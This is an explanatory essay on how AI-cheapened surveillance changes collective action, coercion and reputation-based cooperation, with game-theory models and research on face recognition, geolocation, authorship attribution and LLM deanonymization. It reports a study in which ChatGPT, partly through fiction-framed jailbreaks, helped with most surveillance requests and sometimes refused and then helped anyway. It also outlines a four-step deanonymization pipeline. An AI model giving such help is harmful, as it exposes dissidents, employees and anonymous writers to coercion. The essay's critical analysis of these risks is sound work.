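# How AI-driven gains in mutual observability change collective action and coercion

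## What observability is and why it matters for collective action

Observability is the likelihood that others will learn of an act and who did it. A vote by show of hands has high observability and a secret ballot has almost none. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study it because people often act differently when others can find out what they did. Much of what groups need, from clean rivers to limits on a ruler's power, depends on what each member does when doing nothing would be easier.

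Artificial intelligence raises observability mainly by making it cheaper. Cameras, phones and payment systems have recorded daily life for decades, but people had to search the records, identify faces and interpret what they found. States watched their populations long before AI, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out, but AI dramatically reduces the money and labour needed to do so at scale. It may also reduce the skill needed. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that a general chatbot complied with 91.7% of twelve prompts that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as face recognition with social scoring. The sample is small, however, and a written plan is far from a working system.

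Easier observation can help a group or hurt it. Cameras and software that let residents see which household dumps rubbish in the shared yard may stop the dumping, but the same tools could let police see who went to a demonstration, and that may stop the demonstrations.

### Two forms of collective action

Collective action is action that members of a group take together for a shared purpose. It often fails even when everyone wants the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a collective action problem as a situation where every member does better if all do something than if none do, but conflicting interests risk leaving them all worse off.

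The most familiar form is contributing to a shared good, such as national defence or clean air. The obstacle here is free riding, or sharing in a common benefit without contributing to it. Members are most tempted to free ride when their benefit comes mainly from what others contribute, when contributing takes more from them than it returns, and when one person's choice hardly affects the rest. David Hume illustrated this in 1739–40 with a meadow that needs draining. Two neighbours can agree to drain it, because they can easily "know each other's mind" and each sees that the project fails if he drops out. A thousand people will probably never manage it, since each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the others.

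The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed a common resource without state regulation or private ownership. The conditions she identified include that members care about being known as trustworthy and that they can informally monitor and sanction one another. Small, close-knit groups meet these conditions more easily. Easier observation might therefore let Hume's thousand people monitor one another more as two neighbours do.

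Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) models resistance to people in power as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, officials respect citizens' rights only when it is in their interest, and citizens find it hard to agree unaided on how to make them do so. In a pure coordination problem, people want to act together and lack only the information to do it. Someone may be willing to march with a hundred thousand others but not with fifty.

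Real protests mix the two forms, because people who stay at home still enjoy whatever freedom the marchers win. Seeing that a neighbour is keen to join does not always encourage others. In the model in *Collective action with uncertain payoffs*, citizens must guess both how much a successful revolt would benefit them and what others will do, and a citizen who is too willing to revolt reduces other people's incentive to join. Presumably they learn little from his joining about whether the cause is worth the risk.

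So the two forms require different information. People who share a good need to know what others have done, while people deciding whether to resist need to know what others are about to do.

### The public goods game in numbers

Economists study the first form with the public goods game, an experiment in which each player keeps money or pays it into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version with four players who start each round with 20 tokens. Every token that a player pays in returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, the payer included. A player who contributes *c* therefore ends the round with

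20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

The 0.4 is the pot's multiplier divided by the size of the group, as *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) defines it, so the multiplier here is 1.6. If players contribute all or nothing, the outcomes are these:

| Players who pay in all 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
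|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who contributes 20 tokens gets back only 8, so keeping them leaves him 12 tokens better off, whatever the other three do. If he keeps his tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, he ends with 44 instead of 32, and each of the others drops to 24. Players who care only about their own earnings will all keep their tokens and finish with 20 each, when they could have had 32 by all contributing everything. If everyone contributes 10 tokens, each ends with 26, by the arithmetic in *Measuring Player's Behaviour Change over Time in Public Goods Game* (2016), but each could still gain by quietly giving less.

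Real players' contributions fall towards the predicted zero but don't quite reach it. In the last of ten rounds of Fehr and Gächter's basic game, between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing and the rest contributed little.

### When being seen changes what people do

Suppose that an act is worth *g* to the person considering it. Let *p* be the chance that others see the act and know who did it, and let *L* be the loss that follows if they do. A person who weighs the averages gives the act up when

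*p* × *L* > *g*.

The reasoning goes back to the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time, so a higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment means fewer offences. His *p* is the chance of conviction, which takes evidence and a court. The inequality here doesn't require a conviction, and *L* may be a fine, a beating, a lost friendship or worse business partners to choose from next year.

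In a second version of the game, Fehr and Gächter showed players each other's contributions after every round, without names, and let them pay to cut one another's earnings. Each punishment point took away a tenth of what the target had made that round, so a lone free rider with 44 tokens loses 4.4 per point. Two points leave him with 35.2, still more than the 32 he would have had by contributing, but three leave him with 30.8. His act is always visible, so *p*, the chance that he is seen, is 1, and three points are enough to deter him because they take 13.2 tokens and free riding gained him only 12. If the others saw his choice only some of the time, even taking all 44 tokens would deter him only if *p* were above 12/44, or about 27%.

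Punishment kept average contributions at between 50% and 95% of the tokens, and in groups that stayed together for all ten rounds, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round. Punishing cost the punishers money and could not earn them anything back. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to contributors' anger at free riders. In this experiment, the players themselves set *L*.

The inequality also shows how punishment can change when raising *p* becomes cheaper. Becker noted that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to catch few offenders and punish them severely. Raising the chance of conviction required spending on police, judges and juries, while harsher sentences seemed almost free. He listed fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers among the technologies that make enforcement cheaper, and AI is another. When catching people costs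 little, small penalties can replace large ones. A fine of 50 imposed nine times in ten has an expected cost of 45, the same as a fine of 4,500 imposed once in a hundred times. Which deters a person more depends on their taste for risk. Becker interpreted the American data of his time as showing that certainty of punishment deterred more than severity, which in his model means that offenders liked risk.

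False accusations weaken deterrence. If the system also blames innocent people with probability *q*, they lose *q* × *L* on average, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *g*. A watcher who catches 60% of offenders and wrongly accuses 50% of everyone else deters about as much as one who catches 10% and never accuses an innocent person, but does far more harm.

The inequality applies to a demonstrator as well as to a free rider. If *g* is what marching is worth to her and *L* is the job she would lose, a high enough *p* keeps her at home. Whether AI helps by raising *p* therefore depends on which act people give up and on who sets *L*. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, reached a similar conclusion about AI as a participant in groups, rather than as a means of watching them. They reviewed the research and found that AI does not consistently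 erode or strengthen cooperation, and that its effect depends heavily on incentives and institutions.

### Reputation, conformity and coercion

A person's reputation is what others believe about them based on their past behaviour. It can last for years after that behaviour, and it rewards contributors when people prefer to help those who have helped others. Someone who contributes to a common pot she thinks worthwhile, partly for her reputation, has not compromised her beliefs.

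Conformity is doing what others expect, against one's own judgment or taste, to keep their good opinion. A player who thinks the shared pot is a waste of money but pays in to avoid disapproval is conforming. She looks just like a willing contributor from the outside, even on camera.

Coercion is getting people to act against their will by threatening to harm them. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard modern analysis in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises. The coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and lets them know that doing it will have a consequence that makes it less attractive. The target finds the threat credible and holds back, at least partly because of it. Mere disapproval is not coercion in this sense. People who conform risk losing others' good opinion, which can happen without anyone deciding to withdraw it, whereas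 a coercer chooses the loss and makes it conditional on the act in advance.

The boundary between punishing free riders and coercing people is not always clear. John Stuart Mill wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that people who depend on others' goodwill for their living could fear stigma as much as the law. He argued that social intolerance does not destroy unpopular opinions but "induces men to disguise them". Fehr and Gächter cite the British miners' strike of 1984, when strikers' communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams and choirs and made them sing on their own in chapel. The strikers saw these men as free riders on a shared sacrifice, but a miner who thought the strike was a mistake could reasonably have called this treatment coercion.

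### Four questions to ask of any gain in observability

1. Who sees whom? Under mutual observability the members of a group can all see one another. Under one-sided observability one party sees the others and they cannot see it. Footage of a street can go to everyone who lives there or only to the police. Residents who all have it can learn about each other and can check on the police as well. If only the police have it, the residents learn nothing, even about one another. The miners' villages are a reminder that mutual observability can be harsh too.

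2. What do they see? It may be acts, earnings, opinions or associates. A list of contributions in the public goods game exposes the lone free rider, while a list of earnings puts him at the top. Access to opinions and associates lets a watcher move against people before they have done anything. It also matters whether observers can connect one act with the next. Fehr and Gächter's software shuffled the order of the other players' contributions every round, so people could punish a low contribution on the spot but nobody could build up a reputation.

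3. Is the seeing common knowledge? A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each privately know that their instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows, until one of them says it aloud. Slides from the University of Illinois show why this matters for revolt, using a model by the economist Michael Chwe. Four people will each revolt only if at least three do. Arrange them in a square, where each knows the minds of two neighbours, and everyone knows of three willing people, yet all four stay at home, because no one can be sure that the neighbours know of enough others. Now use the same number of links to join three of them in a triangle, with the fourth attached to one corner. The three in the triangle revolt. Common knowledge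 matters to a coercer as well, since a hidden camera may catch people but cannot frighten those who do not suspect it.

4. Who can punish? Being seen may change little if nothing follows from it. When experimenters have shown players everyone's individual contributions but given them no means of punishing, contributions have stayed the same or fallen slightly, according to the studies that Fehr and Gächter cite and two extra sessions of their own. Punishment also costs something, so a group that relies on its members to do it has a fresh temptation to free ride, this time on the punishing. A government with police on salary has much less of that problem. John Locke feared rulers more than neighbours for a related reason, which was that rulers can organise force.

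## What AI makes it cheaper to see and infer

Before anyone can reward or punish an act, someone has to find out about it. That means recording what happened, working out who did it, linking that record to others about the same person, inferring what the records leave out, and summarising the result for whoever will act on it. AI has made every step cheaper, but it does some much better than others.

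### Recording

AI can now infer facts that photos and other records don't state, such as where an ordinary, uncaptioned street photo was taken. An investigator previously had to compare its road markings, trees and rooftops with places he knew. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial AI models on 525 photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything else that gave the place away. The models listed the visual clues and then narrowed the location from region to street. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within a kilometre of the right spot and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents a photo.

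Broad features such as climate and vegetation mostly helped the models identify the right region, and small local details helped them identify the right street. Shi and colleagues therefore built a defence that alters a few of the local details, which cut the share of photos that Gemini placed within a kilometre of their true location to 3.8%. The defence only protects photos that people alter before posting.

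### Identifying faces

People often fail to recognise strangers. In two standard tests, people judge whether a pair of pictures shows the same person, and error rates have reached about a third, according to Policing Insight, a police news site.

Face-recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so it can search millions of photos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests competing programs. In its March 2025 results, software from Keyless searched 1.6 million mugshots using webcam pictures and ranked the right person first 99.93% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the database. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its software had come first in NIST's search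 of 12 million people and had made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry.

For *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST put his 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched for it using later photos of himself. Algorithms from about 2023 could find him in sunglasses or with his head turned 60 degrees, and algorithms from 2026 found him in full profile. He concludes that a search will always succeed if the software is recent and among the best, the database holds a fairly recent photo of the person, and the search image is unaltered and reasonably clear. Twins remain a problem, and very small, blurry images can produce false matches.

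Bigger databases make it harder to identify someone by their face. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews work by Pangelinan and colleagues, who found that larger databases are more likely to include a strong lookalike.

The software in use can also lag far behind the best. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the program that British police used to search their national database and found that it produced false matches for 5.5% of Black people, 4.0% of Asian people and 0.04% of white people, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that the police were using a 2020 version that its maker had since updated several times. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory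 facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said that her office had learned of the bias only the week before.

### Identifying writers

Identifying an anonymous writer used to take an expert, a short list of suspects and samples of the suspects' prose. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed AI models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no expert help, list of suspects, writing samples or web access.

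Their main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also named the account behind 31% of recent comments on the forum site Reddit, almost twice as many as a model Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. In a similar task, Gloire and Mitra (2026) asked human experts and models to identify who wrote anonymised papers. The experts were right 11% of the time and the models 42% (*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*).

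Claude is rarely confident when it is wrong. When it put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. Someone who acts only on its confident answers will therefore rarely accuse the wrong person.

Claude can identify people whose writing was probably in its training data. It named the writer of 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users who had not posted there. Little-known writers are mostly safe, at least from this method. Prolific writers have few defences, because deleting old posts does not remove them from a model already trained on them. Asking another AI to disguise the style of Reddit comments cut an earlier Claude model's success rate only from 16.8% to 10.4%.

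Anonymous writers are easier to identify from a list of candidates. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. An employer trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint has a similar list of staff, but it would help much less if the staff had published little.

### Linking records

Most people have not published enough for a model to identify them by their style, so identifying them requires connecting an anonymous account with another record, such as a professional profile. Very few details can be enough to do this, since postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. But using such details used to require structured data or hours of a skilled investigator's time.

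Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from their online posts from start to finish. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. They then gave an agent with web search a description of each person, based on their posts. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4. At that rate, searching for 10,000 users would cost at most $40,000.

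For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues divided the work into four steps:

1. A model extracts personal details from each user's posts.
2. Software picks out the candidates whose details are most similar, a hundred in this test.
3. A stronger model reasons about which candidate, if any, is the same person.
4. The model gives a confidence score, and the attacker discards doubtful matches.

They used this to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the matches were correct, they found 45.1% of the people. They found 0.1% with an older statistical method and 4.4% with their method without the reasoning step.

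These people had linked their accounts publicly, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide. People who share more are also easier to find. In a test with film fans on Reddit, the method linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of its matches correct. AI companies will struggle to block such searches because each step looks like harmless summarising or ranking.

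### Inferring traits, views and ties

People who never state their age or job may still reveal it by mentioning exams, rent or children. Other people can pick up on these hints, but they are slow and often wrong. In an experiment in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), people guessed twelve private traits of users from their posts with images. They were right 36% of the time, compared with 54% for the best AI model. On occupation, people were right 55% of the time and the model 92%. Models that can browse the web can also collect the posts themselves. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that such models could open people's profiles and infer their demographics with moderate to high accuracy.

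Longer post histories give better results. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer eight traits, including income, education and relationship status, from invented post histories. The model was correct 86.7% of the time. It was correct 84.6% of the time on 208 real Reddit users, for whom only age and sex were known. An age range counted as correct if it included the true age. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would probably do better.

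Political views seem harder to infer, at least from indirect evidence. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model guessed people's traits from the ads they saw online. It got their employment right 53% of the time, compared with 38% for human annotators, but their preferred party only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for the annotators. Guesses this inaccurate would be a poor way for a government to find opponents, although daily posts about politics are much better evidence than the ads someone sees.

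Working out the ties between people by hand means reading through their messages and mapping who talks to whom. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent show that ChatGPT, given only a plain request, wrote a program that stores a Telegram group's messages, maps the connections between members and ranks the ten most influential accounts. They judged how useful ChatGPT's answers were but did not measure how accurately such a program identifies leaders.

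### Summarising for someone who acts

An analyst who reads thousands of posts also has to explain his conclusion to whoever will act on it. Khan and colleagues automated this explanation too. Their system turns a person's posts into a network of facts, each linked to the post it came from, and cites the relevant posts with every conclusion. For the Reddit users, it typically cited about 3% of their posts.

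The system cites a person's posts as evidence for what it infers about their traits. It was meant to help people find and remove posts that reveal those traits, but it would help an investigator just as much. Two annotators who didn't know how the system had chosen the evidence judged that it supported the conclusion in 85% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen posts. However, a model that saw only the cited posts inferred the trait correctly just 52% of the time. An official who checks the citations might therefore approve a conclusion that the posts don't fully support.

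He might not check at all. Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez compared six government AI systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies* and found that human oversight fails when operators do not follow the system's rules.

### How much a chatbot will help

Someone still has to build these tools, and Hussain and Vincent tested how far a free chatbot would help an ordinary user to do so. In their study, published in October 2026, they put 110 requests to ChatGPT's public website without logging in. Half were plain requests. The other half used jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety rules, for instance by presenting the request as part of a novel. The requests fell into seven categories:

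| Category | Requests | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 91.7% |
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 15 | 80.0% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 70.6% |
| Inferring private traits | 16 | 68.8% |
| Writing surveillance code | 17 | 64.7% |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 53.3% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44.4% |

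ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 66.4% overall. It sometimes refused and then helped anyway. For example, it declined to help a government identify and suppress dissidents, but then described how such a system would combine camera footage, phone records and social media to find organisers.

The study is exploratory, and its percentages apply only to these 110 requests. Hussain and Vincent refined the requests by trial and error, tried each jailbreak once, and could not tell which version of ChatGPT they were using, because OpenAI does not disclose it on the public site. One person graded the answers, though two AI models given the same task agreed with that person 84.5% to 95.5% of the time. Hussain and Vincent did not compare the answers with web search results. They think the main danger is that a chatbot gathers scattered information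 in one place and adapts it to the user's situation, which would help an unskilled person more than an engineer.

### Why a 99% accurate tool flags mostly innocent people

Suppose a government wants to find 100 protest organisers among a million people, using a tool that flags 99% of organisers and clears 99% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 99 | 1 | 100 |
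| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The tool flags about 10,000 people, and fewer than one in a hundred of them is an organiser, because its low error rate applies to 999,900 innocent people and there are only 100 organisers to find.

The tool would still be useful to the police because it cuts their search from a million people to 10,000. A second tool that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes would cut the list to about 198 people, roughly half of them organisers. But the tools' mistakes would probably overlap. For example, both might wrongly flag someone who argues about politics online all day but has never organised anything.

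Face recognition can avoid this problem with a much lower rate of false alarms. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from London's live police cameras in 2024–25 were correct. A system that wrongly flagged 1% of passers-by could not have come close to that accuracy, because hardly anyone in the city is on a watchlist. But nobody may ever discover that a tool has wrongly labelled someone an organiser, because that is a matter of judgement, whereas a second photo or an identity card can settle whose face it is.

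A watcher can also reduce false alarms by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, the same proportion as in the example, their method could still find 9% of these people with 90% of its matches correct. In the example, the watcher would correctly identify nine organisers and wrongly flag one innocent person.

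That estimate is uncertain because it depends on a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, and the test included only about 5,000 accounts that had no match. A method that wrongly matched one account in 10,000 would have about a 60% chance of making no mistakes in a test of that size. Among a million people, it would produce about 100 false matches alongside the nine true ones.

### Why an inaccurate tool can still deter

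A tool whose alarms are 99% false can deter protest almost as well as a perfect one if the government punishes everyone it flags. Someone thinking of organising a protest cares how much organising raises her own chance of punishment, not what share of the flagged people are innocent. That increase is the *p* − *q* in the condition (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *g*, and here it is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. The government would also punish 9,999 innocent people.

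Punishing 10,000 people is expensive. A government that can't jail them all might impose milder penalties, which lowers *L*, or it might investigate first and punish only those whose guilt it can confirm, which lowers both *p* and *q*.

How much a surveillance tool deters people also depends on how accurate they believe it is. The philosopher Michel Foucault wrote about the panopticon, a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. Sania, Ziosi and Barez use his account to explain how surveillance makes people obey before anyone punishes them. If citizens believe that a tool catches 99% of organisers, it will deter them as though it did, even if it catches only 10%. They may eventually learn the truth, but only if someone takes the risk and gets away with it, and others hear about it. Vague rules add to the effect, because people who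 don't know what will get them flagged may avoid anything that might.

### Who holds the tools

Governments have the most records to search. Democracies use these tools as well as dictatorships, and Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. One feature they identify as enabling authoritarian practices is that officials use administrative data, collected for other purposes, for policing and political punishment. Russia also automatically scans online text for content it wants to suppress.

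Private firms supply much of the technology. IDEMIA Public Security says it serves 600 government, state and federal agencies. Makers of general-purpose AI can cut off some users. Hussain and Vincent report that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it traced to China, whose users had been debugging a tool to spot human rights protests on social media and report them to the Chinese authorities. A company can't cut off people who have downloaded its model and run it on their own computers.

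Employers have their staff's emails and calendars. When Hussain and Vincent asked ChatGPT to design a product for secretly profiling employees, it described how to estimate who was likely to resign, who agreed with management and who might file a complaint. It added warnings about privacy law. Such a product would let an employer act against a possible complaint before anyone filed it.

Ordinary people can afford many of the same tools. For less than 20 cents, anyone can have a model guess where a photo was taken, and Grother lists several face-search websites, including PimEyes. A stalker could use these tools, and so could a protester who wants to identify a violent police officer. But the protester will find the officer only if his picture is on the open web, whereas US immigration officers have used face recognition to search driving-licence databases.

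## How reputation sustains cooperation

Seeing what others do helps a group only if its members treat one another differently as a result. The simplest way is reciprocity, which means helping people who help and refusing those who don't. Researchers usually study it with the donation game, in which one player, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*. Everyone is better off if all donors help, but each donor saves *c* by refusing.

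In direct reciprocity, people help those who have helped them. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, is to cooperate at first and then do whatever the other person did last time. It works between people who meet repeatedly, like Hume's two neighbours, but not between strangers who meet once.

In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others. If Ann helps Bob and Carol hears about it, Carol may later help Ann, even if they have never met. Ann's reward depends on Carol finding out, so observability matters much more here than between neighbours, who know how they have treated each other.

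### How well people must know one another's records

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, calculated how much strangers must know about one another for reputation to sustain cooperation. In their simplest model, a player's score is good if he helped the last time he was a donor and bad if he refused. A donor knows the recipient's score with probability *q*. Discriminators help unless they know that the recipient's score is bad, and defectors never help. Whichever strategy earns more spreads through the population.

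The shortest derivation uses the payoffs in Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, where everyone acts once as a donor and once as a recipient in each round. Suppose that nobody makes mistakes and that everyone is a discriminator except for one defector. After the first round:

- A discriminator pays *c* and always receives *b*, because her score is good. She earns *b* − *c*.
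- The defector pays nothing. Donors who know his score refuse him and the rest help, so he earns (1 − *q*) × *b* on average.

Discriminators do better if *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*) × *b*, which simplifies to

*q* > *c*/*b*.

If a donor gives up 1 to help and the recipient gains 4, *q* must be above 0.25. At exactly 0.25, discriminators and defectors both earn 3 per round. The requirement on *q* is the earlier condition *p* × *L* > *g* in another form, because a donor who refuses to help saves *c* but loses *b* if the next donor knows about the refusal.

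The defector also gets one free round before he has a record. Cooperation therefore needs people to keep interacting, for more than (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*) rounds on average in Nowak and Sigmund's version, where each player is either a donor or a recipient in any one round. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, the numbers are:

| Chance *q* that a donor knows the score | Discriminator earns per round | Defector earns per round | Average rounds needed |
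|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 3.6 | cooperation fails |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.0 | cooperation fails |
| 0.30 | 3 | 2.8 | more than 11 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2.0 | more than 3 |
| 1.00 | 3 | 0.0 | more than 1.7 |

Raising *q* reduces the number of rounds needed most when *q* is just above the threshold. An increase from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the number from 11 to 3, while an increase from 0.5 to 1 saves only about one more round.

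People must also act on what they know. In Brandt and Sigmund's model, helping is worthwhile only if discriminators make up more than *c*/(*bq*) of the population. In the example, this threshold is half the population when *q* is 0.5. It is still a quarter when everyone knows everything, so better surveillance cannot sustain cooperation if too few people care how others behave.

Reputation sustains cooperation less well in large groups because each person sees a smaller share of what others do. Nowak and Sigmund simulated groups in which about ten randomly chosen people saw each act. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. AI could remove the disadvantage of large groups, since a recording can reach a thousand people as easily as ten. Strangers also need to connect the record with the person in front of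 them, which face recognition and account linking make easier.

### Which refusals should count against someone

Nowak and Sigmund's scoring rule treats every refusal to help as bad, even when the refusal punishes a defector. If Ann refuses to help Bob because he never helps anyone, her own score turns bad, and the next donor may refuse her. Someone who helps everybody, including Bob, keeps a good score. Unconditional helpers therefore do at least as well as discriminators like Ann and can replace them, and defectors then exploit the unconditional helpers. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, this cycle repeated endlessly, and cooperation lasted much longer without unconditional helpers.

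Brandt and Sigmund found that if people sometimes fail to help by accident and *q* stays constant, defectors eventually take over completely. They also found that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can resist defectors if people learn more about others as they get older and make more acquaintances.

Another solution is to consider who was refused. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, compare four rules, which differ only in how they treat dealings with people in bad standing:

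| Rule | Helping a good person | Refusing a good person | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Mild ("simple standing") | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern ("stern judging") | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Ann can refuse Bob without harming her reputation under both the mild and the stern rule, but under the stern rule, helping him would harm it.

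In the 2000s, Ohtsuki and Iwasa checked 4,096 combinations of a strategy and a judging rule and found eight, now called the leading eight, that keep cooperation high and resist defectors. The mild and stern rules are both among them. All eight let a person in good standing refuse to help someone in bad standing without blame, and let a person in bad standing recover by helping someone in good standing, according to *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*.

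*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) extends the search to 1,048,576 combinations and to several kinds of social dilemma. It finds 1,024 combinations that are both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, people judge as good exactly those who do what they would do themselves. The stern rule meets this condition, because discriminators refuse to help bad people and expect others to refuse too. The mild rule does not, because discriminators refuse to help bad people but think just as well of those who do help them. Unconditional helpers can therefore spread under the mild rule in some games, although not in the donation game. The most robust combinations also include contrition, meaning that people in bad standing help everyone until they recover their reputation.

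Under the stern rule, anyone who helps an outcast becomes one. This pressure protects the shared good when people are outcast for free riding, but it works just as well when they are outcast for holding an unpopular opinion. A friend who kept talking to a miner after the miner broke the strike would have faced the same pressure.

### When people judge for themselves

Peña and colleagues assume public assessment, in which everyone shares the same opinion of each person. A central authority or fast gossip could produce this agreement. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* points out that communities have long built institutions that broadcast information about people's behaviour. Under private assessment, people form their own opinions, so even those who apply the same rule can disagree if they saw different acts or if one of them misread an act.

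When everyone uses the stern rule, one error can spread. Suppose Ann mistakenly thinks that Bob refused to help someone. Carol then helps Bob. Everyone else approves, but Ann thinks Carol helped a bad person and lowers her opinion of Carol. When Ann later refuses to help Carol, the others see Ann refuse a good person and turn against her. Under the mild rule, Ann would have approved of Carol's help, so the error would have spread more slowly.

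*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies, including *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe and co-authors, 2018), in which disagreements about people's reputations spread until people judged one another harshly and cooperation collapsed. These disagreements can also divide a population into hostile camps.

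Murase and Hilbe proved a more general result. If people's opinions of others are statistically independent, so that you can't infer Carol's opinion of Bob from Ann's, no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable, which means that none can reliably keep rival strategies out. When Ann helps or refuses Bob, Carol judges her according to Carol's opinion of Bob. If Ann's own opinion gives her no clue to Carol's, refusing the people she thinks are bad does no more for her reputation than refusing people at random. Discriminating is therefore never better for her than a policy of helping everyone if a good reputation is worth what she gives up, and nobody if it isn't.

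Cooperation therefore needs people to agree about one another as well as know about one another, and an increase in *q* doesn't guarantee agreement. People who watch the same video of someone will probably agree more than people who each see a different moment of that person's life. But if everyone picks their own clips from a huge archive, they could end up with many different opinions.

### Looking twice and forgiving once

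Michel-Mata and colleagues modeled what happens when information about others is abundant but people still judge privately. Each person looks at several of another's acts before deciding whether that person is good or bad. Helping gives the recipient five times what the helper gives up, and people make mistakes 2% of the time, both in acting and in judging.

When people looked at a single act and applied the stern rule, defectors took over. Looking at two acts and requiring both to be good did not help, because a second look is another chance to see a mistake. But when people looked at two acts and required only one to be good, a policy Michel-Mata and colleagues call "look twice, forgive once", over 99.8% of interactions were cooperative once the population had settled on it.

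Suppose a decent person's acts look bad 5% of the time, so an observer who judges her on one act condemns her 5% of the time. If the observer sees two acts, the strict policy of condemning her when either looks bad raises that to 9.75%, while the forgiving policy of condemning her only when both look bad lowers it to 0.25%. But the forgiving policy also lets more bad people through. Someone whose acts look good only 20% of the time passes 20% of the time when judged on one act and 36% of the time when judged on two under the forgiving policy.

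The forgiving policy also survived when part of the population used scoring and the rest used the stern rule. But under the stern rule with private opinions, a few forgiving people cannot displace a population of defectors, because they mistake too many defectors for good people and help them.

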